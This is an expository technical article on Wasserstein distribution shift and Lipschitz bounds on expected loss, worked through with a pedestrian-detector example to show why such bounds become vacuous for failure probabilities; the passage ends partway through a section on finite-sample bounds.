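# Lipschitz bounds on expected loss under Wasserstein distribution shift, and why they fail for failure probabilities

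## Distribution shift, transport distance and Lipschitz constants

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and the inputs it receives in use. If a hospital tests an image classifier on scans from its own machine, the error rate it measures may not hold at a second hospital with a different machine. The Lipschitz bound on expected loss is a basic tool for reasoning about such shifts. If a loss (a number for how badly the model does on an input) changes at a limited rate as the input moves, then the average loss can rise by at most that rate times the average distance the inputs move. Engineers often want the same kind of guarantee for the probability of a failure, but the bound does not provide one, because a failure either happens or does not, so its value jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing at a limited rate.

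### Tested inputs and the inputs met in use

Suppose that how well a car's pedestrian detector works depends only on the visibility on the road, in metres. A real detector takes in an image with millions of pixel values, but using a single number lets us place every input on a line. The detector takes longer to recognise a person in haze. Say its warning is delayed by 0.02 seconds for each metre of visibility below 200, so that the delay is zero at 200 metres and beyond, 2 seconds at 100 metres and 3 seconds at 50. A warning 3 or more seconds late is useless and counts as a failure, so the detector fails whenever visibility is 50 metres or less.

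The delay at visibility x is the loss, ℓ(x). The expected loss is the average loss, weighted by the probability of each input. Suppose visibility was 100 metres on half of the manufacturer's test drives and 200 metres on the other half. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 second, and the failure probability is zero. This distribution of test inputs is the nominal distribution, P. The unknown distribution of inputs on the road is the shifted distribution, Q. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the expected loss the "risk" and point out that a nominal distribution estimated from samples will always differ somewhat from the true one, even if the world hasn't changed.

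A more realistic test campaign might run to 10,000 drives and record 3 failures, a rate of 0.03%. That rate describes only P. Few manufacturers can afford to repeat the campaign for every season, country and camera supplier, and some of the conditions that matter may not exist yet when the test is run. The manufacturer therefore wants an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for every distribution Q within a certain distance of P.

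Such a statement needs a distance between distributions, and there are several. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods for making decisions that hold up under the worst distribution in some set. Early work in that field fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and admitted every distribution that shared them, but very different distributions can have the same moments. Another family of measures, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that P and Q assign to each value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is infinite if Q assigns any probability to a visibility that never occurs under P, whether that visibility is one metre or one kilometre from the tested ones. A transport distance accounts for how far apart the values are, which an argument about limited rates of change requires.

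### Moving probability mass

Think of P as a pile of earth lying along the line, with total mass 1, and of Q as the pile someone wants in its place. A coupling is a plan for turning the first pile into the second: for each pair of places x and y, it fixes how much mass travels from x to y. The plan has to use up exactly the mass that P has at each x and deliver exactly the mass that Q has at each y. In the language of probability, a coupling is a joint distribution of two random variables, X with distribution P and Y with distribution Q. The average distance travelled under the plan is E[d(X, Y)], where d(x, y) is the distance from x to y. The first-order Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any plan achieves:

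W1(P, Q) = minimum over all couplings of E[d(X, Y)]

A small case is easy to do by hand. Keep P as above, with mass 0.5 at 100 metres and 0.5 at 200. Let Q have mass 0.25 at 40 metres (a foggy road) and 0.75 at 200. Write t for the mass that the plan sends from 100 to 40. The rest of the mass at 100, which is 0.5 − t, must go to 200, since Q has mass nowhere else. The place at 40 needs 0.25 in all, so 0.25 − t must come from 200, and the remaining 0.25 + t stays at 200 and travels no distance. The average distance is

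60t + 100(0.5 − t) + 160(0.25 − t) = 90 − 200t.

Since 40 metres needs only 0.25, t can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The average is smallest at t = 0.25, where it equals 40 metres, so W1(P, Q) = 40. The two extreme plans look like this:

| Route | Distance (metres) | Mass, best plan (t = 0.25) | Mass, worst plan (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 40 | 60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
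| 200 to 40 | 160 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 200 to 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average distance | | 40 | 90 |

The best plan keeps the mass in order, moving the lowest quarter of P to the lowest quarter of Q and so on upwards. De Angelis and Gray (2021), in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, prove that this is always optimal on a line. They also prove that W1 is then the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that give the probability of a value at or below each point. If P has 0.5 of its mass at or below some point and Q has 0.25, then at least 0.25 must cross that point under any plan. The ordered plan makes only these necessary crossings, and adding them up along the line gives the area. In the example, the curves are 0.25 apart from 40 to 100 metres, which contributes 15, and from 100 to 200, which contributes 25, so the total is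 again 40.

De Angelis and Gray also show that when every quantile of one distribution lies above the matching quantile of the other, W1 equals the difference between the two means. A haze that lowered visibility on every drive would meet this condition, but the foggy Q does not. Its mean visibility is 160 metres, higher than the 150 under P, even though a quarter of its mass lies below the failure threshold. The means differ by 10 metres, while W1 is 40 metres.

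This shortcut works only in one dimension. Vershik notes in *Kantorovich Metric* that there are apparently no explicit formulas in two or more dimensions. For distributions on finitely many points, finding the optimal transport plan is a linear program, which a computer can solve directly.

### A limit on the average movement only

The radius δ is an assumed upper bound on W1(P, Q). A guarantee "within radius δ" covers every distribution that can be made from P by moving its mass an average distance of at most δ. The definition does not limit how far any one piece of mass may move.

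Suppose every test drive had a visibility of exactly 150 metres, and δ = 1 metre. One distribution within this radius puts every drive at 149 metres, which gives a distance of 1 × 1 = 1 and no failures. Another leaves 99% of the drives at 150 metres and puts the remaining 1% at 50 metres. Its distance is also 0.01 × 100 = 1, but one drive in a hundred now fails. A third moves one drive in a thousand up to 1,150 metres, again at a distance of 1. So a manufacturer who chooses δ = 1 because the visibility sensor may have drifted by a metre has also allowed for rare thick fog, perhaps without meaning to. Wasserstein distances of other orders limit other averages of the movement. The distance of order 2, for instance, is the square root of the average squared movement, so moving 1% of the drives by 100 metres gives a distance of 10, while moving all of them by one metre still gives 1.

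The value of δ has to cover both the sampling error in P and the change in conditions between test and use. For the sampling error, the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues shows that when the true distribution is spread over a bounded region in m dimensions, its distance to the nearest distribution on N points shrinks no faster than N to the power −1/m. At that rate, halving the distance in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many test drives (2 to the tenth power is 1,024). The allowance for changed conditions is an assumption about the future that cannot be settled with test data.

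### How the distance got its names

The Wasserstein distance is older than its name. In 1781 Gaspard Monge posed the problem of carrying soil from an excavation to a fill at the lowest cost, and Rüschendorf (1998), in *Wasserstein-metric*, traces W1 itself, for discrete distributions on a line, to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini in 1914. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed the general theory. In *On the Translocation of Masses* (1942), he defined what is now called a coupling, proposed the minimal work of transport as a distance between mass distributions, and named two practical uses: assigning the output of factories to consumers along a railway network, and levelling a piece of land. Vershik (2007), in *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming*, recalls that Kantorovich's pupil G. Sh. Rubinshtein (usually spelled Rubinstein in English) explained to him in the spring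 of 1957 how the distance relates to Lipschitz functions. Kantorovich and Rubinshtein published the full theory in 1958, including the theorem that W1 is the largest difference between P and Q in the expected value of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. L. N. Vaserstein independently rediscovered the distance while studying random processes in *Markov Processes over Denumerable Products of Spaces, Describing Large Systems of Automata* (1969). Roland Dobrushin called it the "Vasershtein distance" a year later, and English-speaking authors changed the spelling to Wasserstein. Vershik has objected to the name for decades and prefers "Kantorovich metric". Many mathematicians agree with him but still write W.

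### Lipschitz constants

The other half of the argument concerns the loss. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest change in its output per unit of distance moved in its input:

L = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / d(x, y) over all pairs of different inputs x and y

On a graph, the Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest straight line that joins any two points of the curve. The detector's delay changes by 0.02 seconds per metre below 200 metres and is constant above that, so L = 0.02 seconds per metre. Any two inputs 10 metres apart therefore have delays that differ by at most 0.2 seconds.

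The square root has no Lipschitz constant, even on the interval from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 0.01 it rises by 0.1, an average slope of 10. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100, and the slope grows without bound closer to zero. The square root is continuous, so continuity does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. Whether a function has one also depends on the range of inputs. The function x² has none on the whole real line, because its slope grows without bound, but for x between 0 and 200 its slope is at most 400.

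L is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, however improbable, so a single steep stretch sets L for the whole function even if almost no drive ever reaches it. L also depends on the choice of d. Changing the unit in the example is harmless, because measuring in kilometres makes L a thousand times larger and W1 a thousand times smaller, which leaves their product the same. For images, the choice matters more. If d is the Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values, a slight change of lighting over the whole picture can count as a long move, while erasing a small, distant pedestrian counts as a short one. The bound holds for any metric d, so whoever picks d has to justify which changes it treats as large.

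### Failures as a function, and bounds that exclude nothing

The failure set F is the set of inputs on which the model fails, here every visibility of 50 metres or less. The failure indicator equals 1 on F and 0 everywhere else. Its average under P is 1 × P(F) + 0 × (1 − P(F)) = P(F), the probability of failure. A failure probability is therefore an expected loss with the indicator as the loss, and a theorem about expected losses applies to it if the indicator satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

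The indicator, however, has no Lipschitz constant. It is 1 at 50 metres and 0 at 51, a change of 1 over one metre. Between 50 and 50.01 metres the slope is 100 per metre, and it grows without limit as the second point approaches the edge of F. The indicator is 0 for every input outside F, regardless of how far the input is from F (its distance to failure).

The expected delay can also improve while the failure probability gets worse. When P shifts to the foggy Q of the hand computation, the expected delay falls from 1 second to 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8 seconds because most drives now have clear air, but the failure probability rises from 0 to 0.25.

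A vacuous bound is true but excludes nothing. An upper bound of 1, 1.4 or infinity on the failure probability under Q is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Bounds on the expected value of a loss can also be vacuous if the loss has a maximum. The detector's delay reaches its maximum of 4 seconds at zero visibility, so a proof that the expected delay is under 5 seconds adds no information. A bound of 0.5 on the failure probability is not vacuous, but it is of little help to a manufacturer who needs to show that fewer than one drive in a million ends in a failure.

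## The Lipschitz bound on expected loss

If the loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two distributions P and Q

|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ L × W1(P, Q),

where E_P[ℓ] is the expected loss under P. An engineer who assumes that W1(P, Q) is at most δ can therefore conclude that the expected loss in use is at most E_P[ℓ] + Lδ, without knowing anything else about Q. This is the Lipschitz bound.

The proof takes three lines. Pick any coupling of an input X drawn from P with an input Y drawn from Q.

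1. E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E[ℓ(Y) − ℓ(X)], because Y has distribution Q and X has distribution P.
2. |E[ℓ(Y) − ℓ(X)]| ≤ E|ℓ(Y) − ℓ(X)| ≤ L × E[d(X, Y)], because an average is never larger in size than the average of the sizes, and because ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. Line 2 holds for every coupling, so it holds for the one with the smallest average distance, which is W1(P, Q).

The pedestrian detector shows how the bound can be loose. Its delay has Lipschitz constant L = 0.02 seconds per metre, and W1 between the test drives and the foggy road was 40 metres, so the expected delay can change by at most 0.8 seconds. It fell by 0.2 seconds. Under the optimal transport plan, a quarter of the drives moved from 100 to 40 metres, which added 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 seconds to the average delay, while another quarter moved from 100 to 200 metres, which subtracted 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 seconds. The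 sizes of these changes add up to 0.8 seconds, but the changes partly cancel because they have opposite signs. The bound must also hold for a Q in which every move increases the loss.

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem is a stronger statement:

W1(P, Q) = the largest value of E_Q[f] − E_P[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

No 1-Lipschitz f gives a difference above W1, by the three-line proof with L = 1. It is harder to prove that some 1-Lipschitz f reaches W1. For the foggy road, f(x) = |x − 100| does, since its average is 50 under P and 90 under Q, a difference of 40.

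The hard half comes from linear programming, where every minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Suppose a haulier offers to take over the earth-moving, buying earth at a price g(x) at each place x and selling it at a price f(y) at each place y. The owner of the earth accepts only if f(y) − g(x) never exceeds the distance from x to y, since otherwise the owner could move the earth more cheaply without the haulier. The haulier's largest possible profit equals the least cost of moving the earth directly. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues proves that, when the cost of transport is a distance, the haulier can make the same maximum profit with a single price list, f = g. The condition on prices then requires f to have Lipschitz constant at most 1.

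The Lipschitz bound needs only one direction of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, that the expectations of a 1-Lipschitz function under P and Q differ by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. The harder direction, that some 1-Lipschitz f attains this distance, shows that no smaller constant works for all losses. However, the f that attains it for a given P and Q is rarely the loss the engineer cares about.

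Take a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.20 on the test distribution. Let L = 5 per unit of distance and δ = 0.02. Then the expected loss under every Q within the radius is at most

0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30.

An engineer who can tolerate an expected loss of 0.25 needs to justify a radius of 0.01. The bound reaches 1 at δ = 0.16 and becomes vacuous. If one can prove only that L is at most 50, the bound at δ = 0.02 is 1.20, which is also vacuous, even if the true constant is 5.

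### One distance for the loss and for transport

The proof uses the same distance d in the Lipschitz condition and in the average distance moved. It is easy to mix two distances by mistake, because people who measure drift often use a different one from people who compute Lipschitz constants. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose L = 5 per unit of Euclidean distance, but an engineer has measured the drift as the largest change in any single number and found 0.02. If all 3,072 numbers change by 0.02, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1, so the expected loss could rise by 5.5. Multiplying L by 0.02 would give an incorrect bound of 0.10.

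If the loss has no Lipschitz constant, the worst-case expected loss can be infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give the example of the squared loss x² with all of P at 0. If a share δ/ρ of the mass moves to a distance ρ, the average distance moved is δ for any ρ, but the expected loss is (δ/ρ) × ρ² = δρ. This grows without limit as ρ increases (with δ = 0.02, it is 2 at ρ = 100 and 200 at ρ = 10,000), so the worst case over any positive radius is infinite. If no point can lie further than 200 from 0, the worst case for δ = 0.02 is 0.02 × 200 = 4.

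### A constant that holds wherever Q can put mass

An engineer can measure how steeply the loss changes around the test inputs, but it may change more steeply elsewhere. Suppose the manufacturer tested the detector only in clear air, at a visibility of 250 metres. The delay is zero there and stays zero until visibility falls below 200 metres, so the slope measured around the test drives is 0. With L = 0, the bound would imply that no change of weather can raise the expected delay. But a Q within δ = 1 metre can have one drive in 250 at zero visibility, where the delay is 4 seconds, and this raises the expected delay to 0.016 seconds. With the correct L = 0.02, the bound allows for 0.02 seconds.

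The proof only needs ℓ(y) − ℓ(x) ≤ L × d(x, y) for every tested input x and every input y that could occur in use, because X always comes from P, Y always comes from Q, and only increases in the loss matter for an upper bound. This is weaker than the Lipschitz condition for all pairs of inputs. In the example it lowers L from 0.02 to 0.016 (a rise of 4 seconds over 250 metres), which makes the bound exact. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) derives its upper bound from a similarly weakened Lipschitz property, with a constant that depends on the data set. The weaker condition still has to be proved for untested inputs, because y can be any input that could occur in use.

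### Where the radius comes from

Of the two things that the radius has to cover, sampling error and a change of conditions, the available theory deals only with sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin for distributions whose tails fall off at least exponentially. In m dimensions, with m not equal to 2, the probability that a sample of N points lies at a distance of ε or more from its source is at most

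c1 × exp(−c2 × N × ε^max(m, 2)) for ε ≤ 1,

where c1 and c2 are constants that depend on m and on the tails. Setting this probability equal to a tolerated error β and solving for N gives the sample size that a given radius requires. For ε = 0.02 and m of 3 or more, that is

N = 50^m × log(c1/β) / c2.

The tolerated error β appears only inside a logarithm, so demanding more confidence has little effect. The dimension m appears in an exponent, and 50^m grows from 125,000 in three dimensions to about 10^17 in ten. For images, which have thousands of dimensions, the formula does not give a radius of useful size.

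Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn accept that the formula is too cautious for practice, for several reasons. The constants from the proof are larger than necessary. The worst-case loss over the ball can still be a valid upper bound when the true distribution lies outside the ball. The formula also depends on the data only through the sample size. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping (resampling the data to see how much results vary) or by cross-validation (fitting on one part of the data and checking on the rest). Both methods use only data from the old distribution, so they too address only sampling error.

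A model that is already trained needs a smaller allowance for sampling error than the theorem of Fournier and Guillin gives, because that theorem covers every possible loss at once. If P is the population that the test inputs came from, E_P[ℓ] can be estimated directly from the sample. When the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the test set has 10,000 fresh inputs, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average) puts E_P[ℓ] below 0.20 + 0.012 with 95% confidence, in any dimension. The bound in the worked example becomes about 0.31, and δ has to cover only the change of conditions. Kuhn and colleagues describe a related reduction when training linear models. These models depend on the input only through one weighted sum, so the problem is in effect one-dimensional and the sampling error shrinks as 1/√N.

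Physical arguments can bound the W1 distance caused by a change of conditions. If each reading of a sensor has drifted by at most one metre, pairing every old reading with its drifted version gives a coupling with an average distance of at most one metre, so W1 is at most one metre. This works when the engineer knows what caused the shift and is confident that nothing else contributed to it.

Data from actual use can show that a radius δ was too small. By the easy half of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the change in the average of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 is a lower bound on W1. If the mean visibility on the road changes by 10 metres, then, apart from sampling noise, δ = 1 was too small. A stable average does not confirm the radius, because the distribution may have shifted in a way that leaves that average unchanged.

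### Labels

A classifier's loss depends on both the input and the correct label, so P and Q are distributions of input-label pairs, and the distance d has to include a cost for changing the label. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) follows a common choice and makes that cost infinite. Within any finite radius, mass can then move only between inputs with the same label. The loss needs to be Lipschitz only in the input, but this choice rules out every shift in how common the labels are. If 1% of the scans at one hospital show a tumour and 2% at another, the distance between the two distributions is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

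Assigning a finite distance c to a label change allows such shifts, but then the Lipschitz condition must also hold across labels, so the loss may differ by at most L × c between two labels of the same input. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the label changes from one class to another, the cross-entropy changes by the difference between their two logits. Suppose logits differ by up to 20 and L = 5. Then c must be at least 4, and changing 1% of the labels takes a transport distance of at least 0.04, which is twice the radius in the worked example.

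If we instead treat the correct label as a fixed function of the input and leave labels out of d, the loss jumps wherever the correct label changes, so it has no Lipschitz constant unless there is a gap between the classes.

### When the bound is exact

For a convex loss on an unbounded input space, the largest expected loss within radius δ of P equals the bound E_P[ℓ] + Lδ, where L is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this for a P that consists of finitely many samples, and Kuhn and colleagues prove it for a general P.

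The construction in the proof moves a small share q of the mass a distance δ/q in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, then lets q shrink to zero. To see why, let ℓ(x) = √(1 + x²) and put all of P at 0. The slope of ℓ is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as x grows, without reaching it, so L = 1. With δ = 0.02, the bound allows the expected loss to rise by at most 0.02. Each row of the table describes a Q at distance exactly 0.02 from P.

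| Share of mass moved | Distance moved | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.0124 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.0190 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 0.0199 |

Moving all the mass a short distance barely raises the expected loss here. The increase approaches 0.02 only as the share of mass that moves shrinks to zero and the distance it moves grows without bound, so no single Q attains it. The survey notes that this is usually the case.

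Kuhn and colleagues extend the result to the average loss over the worst fraction of inputs, called the conditional value at risk in finance. For the worst 1%, the worst-case rise is Lδ/0.01. In the worked example, the mean loss could rise by 0.10, but the average over the worst 1% could rise by 10 if the loss had no upper limit. This is because the entire increase can fall within the worst 1%, and averaging it over 1% of inputs instead of all of them makes it 100 times larger. The bound holds for every Lipschitz loss, and convexity is needed only to show that Q can come arbitrarily close to it.

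### When the bound is loose

Chu and colleagues point out that an ordinary Lipschitz condition cannot guarantee that the bound is exact, since any number above a valid Lipschitz constant also satisfies the condition. Even the smallest valid constant can be too large, as Le and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Let ℓ(x) = |x| for x between −1 and 1, and ℓ(x) = |x|/2 + 1/2 outside that range, and let all of P sit at x = 2. The smallest Lipschitz constant is 1, because the loss has that slope between 0 and 1. From x = 2, moving right raises the loss by only 1/2 per unit. Moving left lowers the loss until x = 0, and the rise after that is too small for the distance travelled to do more harm than moving right. The true worst case is therefore E_P[ℓ] + δ/2, while the Lipschitz bound gives E_P[ℓ] + δ.

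A general formula for the worst case, which the survey gives for losses without downward jumps in the wrong places (upper semicontinuous ones), shows what is going on:

worst-case expected loss = the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of λδ + E_P[ the largest value of ℓ(y) − λ × d(x, y) over all y ].

We can read λ as a penalty per unit of distance on an opponent who tries to raise the loss by moving each tested input x to any y. At λ = L, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so the opponent leaves every input in place and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound. A smaller λ may give a smaller total. In the example by Le and colleagues, no move outweighs its penalty even at λ = 1/2, which proves that the expected loss cannot rise by more than δ/2. However, this bound is harder to compute. Finding the largest value over all y means searching the entire input space for each tested input,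 which is usually intractable for a neural network, while the Lipschitz bound needs only one number.

A bounded input space also makes the bound loose, because the worst case for a convex loss involves moving mass far away. If inputs to the earlier loss √(1 + x²) must lie between −2 and 2, the most harmful Q puts 1% of the mass at 2, which raises the expected loss by 0.0124. The largest slope in that range is 0.89, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.0179, nearly 50% larger. Real inputs are often bounded, as pixel values are. Chu and colleagues list the conditions under which various researchers have proved exactness. For first-order transport, these include convexity and, for losses that need not be convex, growth at the full rate L in the limit of very long moves, which a bounded input space rules out.

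### Slopes of neural networks under cross-entropy loss

Le and colleagues study how tight the bound is for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They begin with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive input, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region a single matrix describes how the logits change with the input.

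They prove that the worst-case expected cross-entropy lies between E_P[ℓ] plus a lower slope times δ and E_P[ℓ] plus an upper slope times δ. With Euclidean distance, the upper slope is √2 times the largest factor by which any region's matrix can stretch a move. The √2 comes from the cross-entropy, which grows fastest when a wrong class's logit rises by as much as the correct class's falls. If each changes by 1, the logits move a distance of √2 and the loss rises by at most 2, a rate of at most √2. The upper slope is an ordinary Lipschitz constant, and the upper half of the theorem is the Lipschitz bound.

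The lower slope comes from the same kind of construction as in the convex case. It is the largest rate at which a wrong class's logit can increase relative to the correct one along a direction that can be followed indefinitely within a single region. The construction moves a small share of one test input's mass far along that direction, and the loss grows at that rate throughout. The upper and lower slopes are equal if the region with the largest stretching factor is unbounded in its steepest direction and the stretching in that direction goes entirely into the gap between two logits. Le and colleagues find a case where they are equal, in a small network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. The lower slope is less informative for image classifiers, because the construction needs unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded.

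The paper has a matching theorem for networks with smooth activation functions, which have no regions of this kind. The upper slope is again a valid Lipschitz constant, but the lower slope, for which the paper only sketches a proof, fails in general. A counterexample can be adapted from the paper's own one-dimensional example. In a network with two classes, suppose the gap between the wrong logit and the correct one grows at rate 1 for x between −1 and 1 and at rate 1/2 outside that range, with the corners smoothed. The only test input is at x = 2. The theorem's lower slope is the steepest growth of the gap anywhere, which is 1. But moving the test input to the right raises the cross-entropy by at most 1/2 per unit, and moving it to the left lowers it. The expected loss can therefore rise by at most δ/2, whereas the theorem implies a rise of at least δ.

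For transformers, the architecture of current language models, known proofs give only an upper limit on the upper slope. This limit is the product of one constant per layer, and the constant for the attention part of a layer grows as √n with the input size n. For Euclidean distance and a model with H layers, the limit grows as n^(H/2). In a text model, n grows with the length of the text. With 12 layers, doubling n multiplies the limit by 2^6 = 64, and going from n = 10 to n = 1,000 multiplies it by 10^12. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but without a better proof, the radius δ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the bound the same.

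### What researchers use the bound for

The bound is most often used in training, where one minimises the average loss plus δ times the model's Lipschitz constant instead of the average loss alone. This penalises models that react strongly to their inputs. Statisticians penalised large weights long before anyone connected such penalties with transport distances, and the bound gives a reason for doing so. In logistic regression, a standard linear method for choosing between two classes, the loss changes with the input at a rate of at most the length of the weight vector. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact in this case if the labels stay fixed, so training against the worst distribution within δ is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of δ times that length.

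The penalty's effect on the best decision depends on the problem. If an investor divides a fixed sum among several assets, the return is linear in the assets' returns, and its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the length of the vector of portfolio shares. As δ grows, the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective, which favors the shortest vector. Among non-negative shares that add up to 1, that is the equal split, and the survey recounts a proof by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that the equal split becomes optimal as δ goes to infinity. If a shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing the demand, the Lipschitz constant of the loss depends on prices and not on the size of the order, so the penalty is the same for every order. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that the best order is then the same for every δ, and suggest this as a reason why plain averaging over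 past data works so well for such problems.

A second use is domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled data from one source is used on unlabelled data from another. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, measure a model's error by the average absolute difference between its output and the correct output. For models with Lipschitz constant at most K, they show that the error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus 2K × W1, plus a remainder. The factor is 2K because the proof uses the difference between two models, which has Lipschitz constant at most 2K. The remainder is the smallest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two sources. It accounts for any change in the relation between inputs and labels, and computing it requires labels from the new source. The method trains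 a network to represent inputs so that W1 between the two sources is small, which reduces the middle term but may increase the remainder.

Le and colleagues apply the bound to tests of robustness. Such tests usually move each input by at most a fixed distance δ. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss under this limit is the average, over the tested inputs, of the worst loss within distance δ of each. A W1 ball of radius δ limits only the average movement, so it contains all the distributions this limit allows and many more. Le and colleagues find that classifiers that do well in the standard tests lose far more accuracy when the same average movement can be spread unevenly across inputs.

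## Why the bound fails for a failure indicator

The failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant, as the pedestrian detector example showed, so using it as the loss in the Lipschitz bound gives no limit on the failure probability under Q.

1. The Lipschitz bound needs a finite L.
2. Between an input in F and an input outside F, the indicator changes by exactly 1, however close together the two are.
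3. Some inputs outside F lie as close as one likes to inputs in F.
4. The change divided by the distance therefore exceeds every finite number, and no finite L exists.

Step 1 comes from the proof of the bound and step 2 from the definition of the indicator. Only step 3 depends on the inputs, and repeated halving proves it whenever there is an input halfway between any two others. The pedestrian detector fails at 50 metres of visibility and works at 51. It works at 50.5 metres, so 50 and 50.5 are a closer pair with the same property, and 50 and 50.25 are closer still. If the detector had failed at the midpoint, the midpoint and 51 would have been the closer pair. The halving never ends, so the bound becomes

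Q(F) ≤ P(F) + ∞ × δ = ∞

for every δ above zero.

An infinite bound stays infinite however small the radius is, so it calls for a different loss or a different argument. A finite bound above 1 is also vacuous, but it becomes informative if δ shrinks enough or if someone proves a smaller L. A bound of 0.10 is not vacuous, but it is far above the one failure in a million drives that the manufacturer can accept. Either the bound is loose, or the failure probability really is 10% under some Q within the radius. If such a Q exists, no better proof will lower the bound, and the manufacturer needs a smaller radius, a better detector, or further knowledge that rules this Q out. To tell the two cases apart, one has to work out the worst-case failure probability.

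### Distance to failure

The distance to failure d_F(x) is the smallest distance the input x must move to reach F. It is 0 for inputs already in F, and for the detector it is x − 50 at any visibility x above 50 metres. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, call it the distance to misclassification. For a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, they give the distance as the score in favour of the correct class divided by the length of the weight vector. Neural networks have no comparable formula, and computing d_F exactly for a large network is generally intractable.

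Turning a share v of the probability at x into failures requires moving that share at least the distance to failure, d_F(x), which uses at least v × d_F(x) of the budget δ.

An opponent who wants as many failures as possible should move the inputs nearest to F first, because a unit of probability moved into F adds the same amount to the failure probability wherever it comes from. If a plan moves a distant input and leaves a nearer one safe, moving an equal amount of probability from the nearer one instead causes as many failures and uses less of the allowed Wasserstein distance. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be divided. It is optimal to take the goods with the highest value per unit of weight first, and the last item may go in only in part.

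Suppose the manufacturer has made ten test drives, one each at visibilities of 40, 52, 60, 90 and 150 metres and five at 200 metres. The empirical distribution gives each drive probability 0.1. The 40-metre drive failed.

| Visibility (metres) | Distance to failure | Budget to move all of it | Budget used so far | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 52 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
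| 60 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 40 | 4 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 100 | 10 | 15.2 | 0.5 |
| 200 (five drives) | 150 | 75 | 90.2 | 1 |

With δ = 1 metre, the opponent moves the 52-metre drive to 50 metres, which leaves 0.8 of the budget. Moving the whole 60-metre drive would use 1, so the opponent moves only 0.08 of its 0.1 probability. The worst-case failure probability is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.28.

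Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show that when P consists of finitely many samples, the opponent can achieve the worst case by moving each input to the nearest point on the edge of F or leaving it alone, splitting at most one input. They also prove that the worst case is the same whether or not F includes its edge, because for any positive radius the opponent can step just over the edge with negligible extra budget. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) gives the same order, in which samples that are already unsafe stay in place and the ones closest to the unsafe set move first.

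Running the procedure backwards gives the radius that a tolerated failure probability allows. According to *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), one takes the tolerated share of samples, choosing those closest to the unsafe set, adds up their distances to it, and divides by the total number of samples. If the result exceeds δ, the failure probability stays within the tolerated level for every Q within δ. A manufacturer who could tolerate 30% would add the three smallest of the ten distances, 0 + 2 + 10, and divide by ten, so any radius below 1.2 metres would be acceptable.

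### A finite constant for a finite test set

The proof of the Lipschitz bound needs the rate condition only for moves that start at a tested input. For the indicator, the steepest such rise starts at the safe tested input nearest to F. If its distance to failure is η, the rate is 1/η, and

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ/η.

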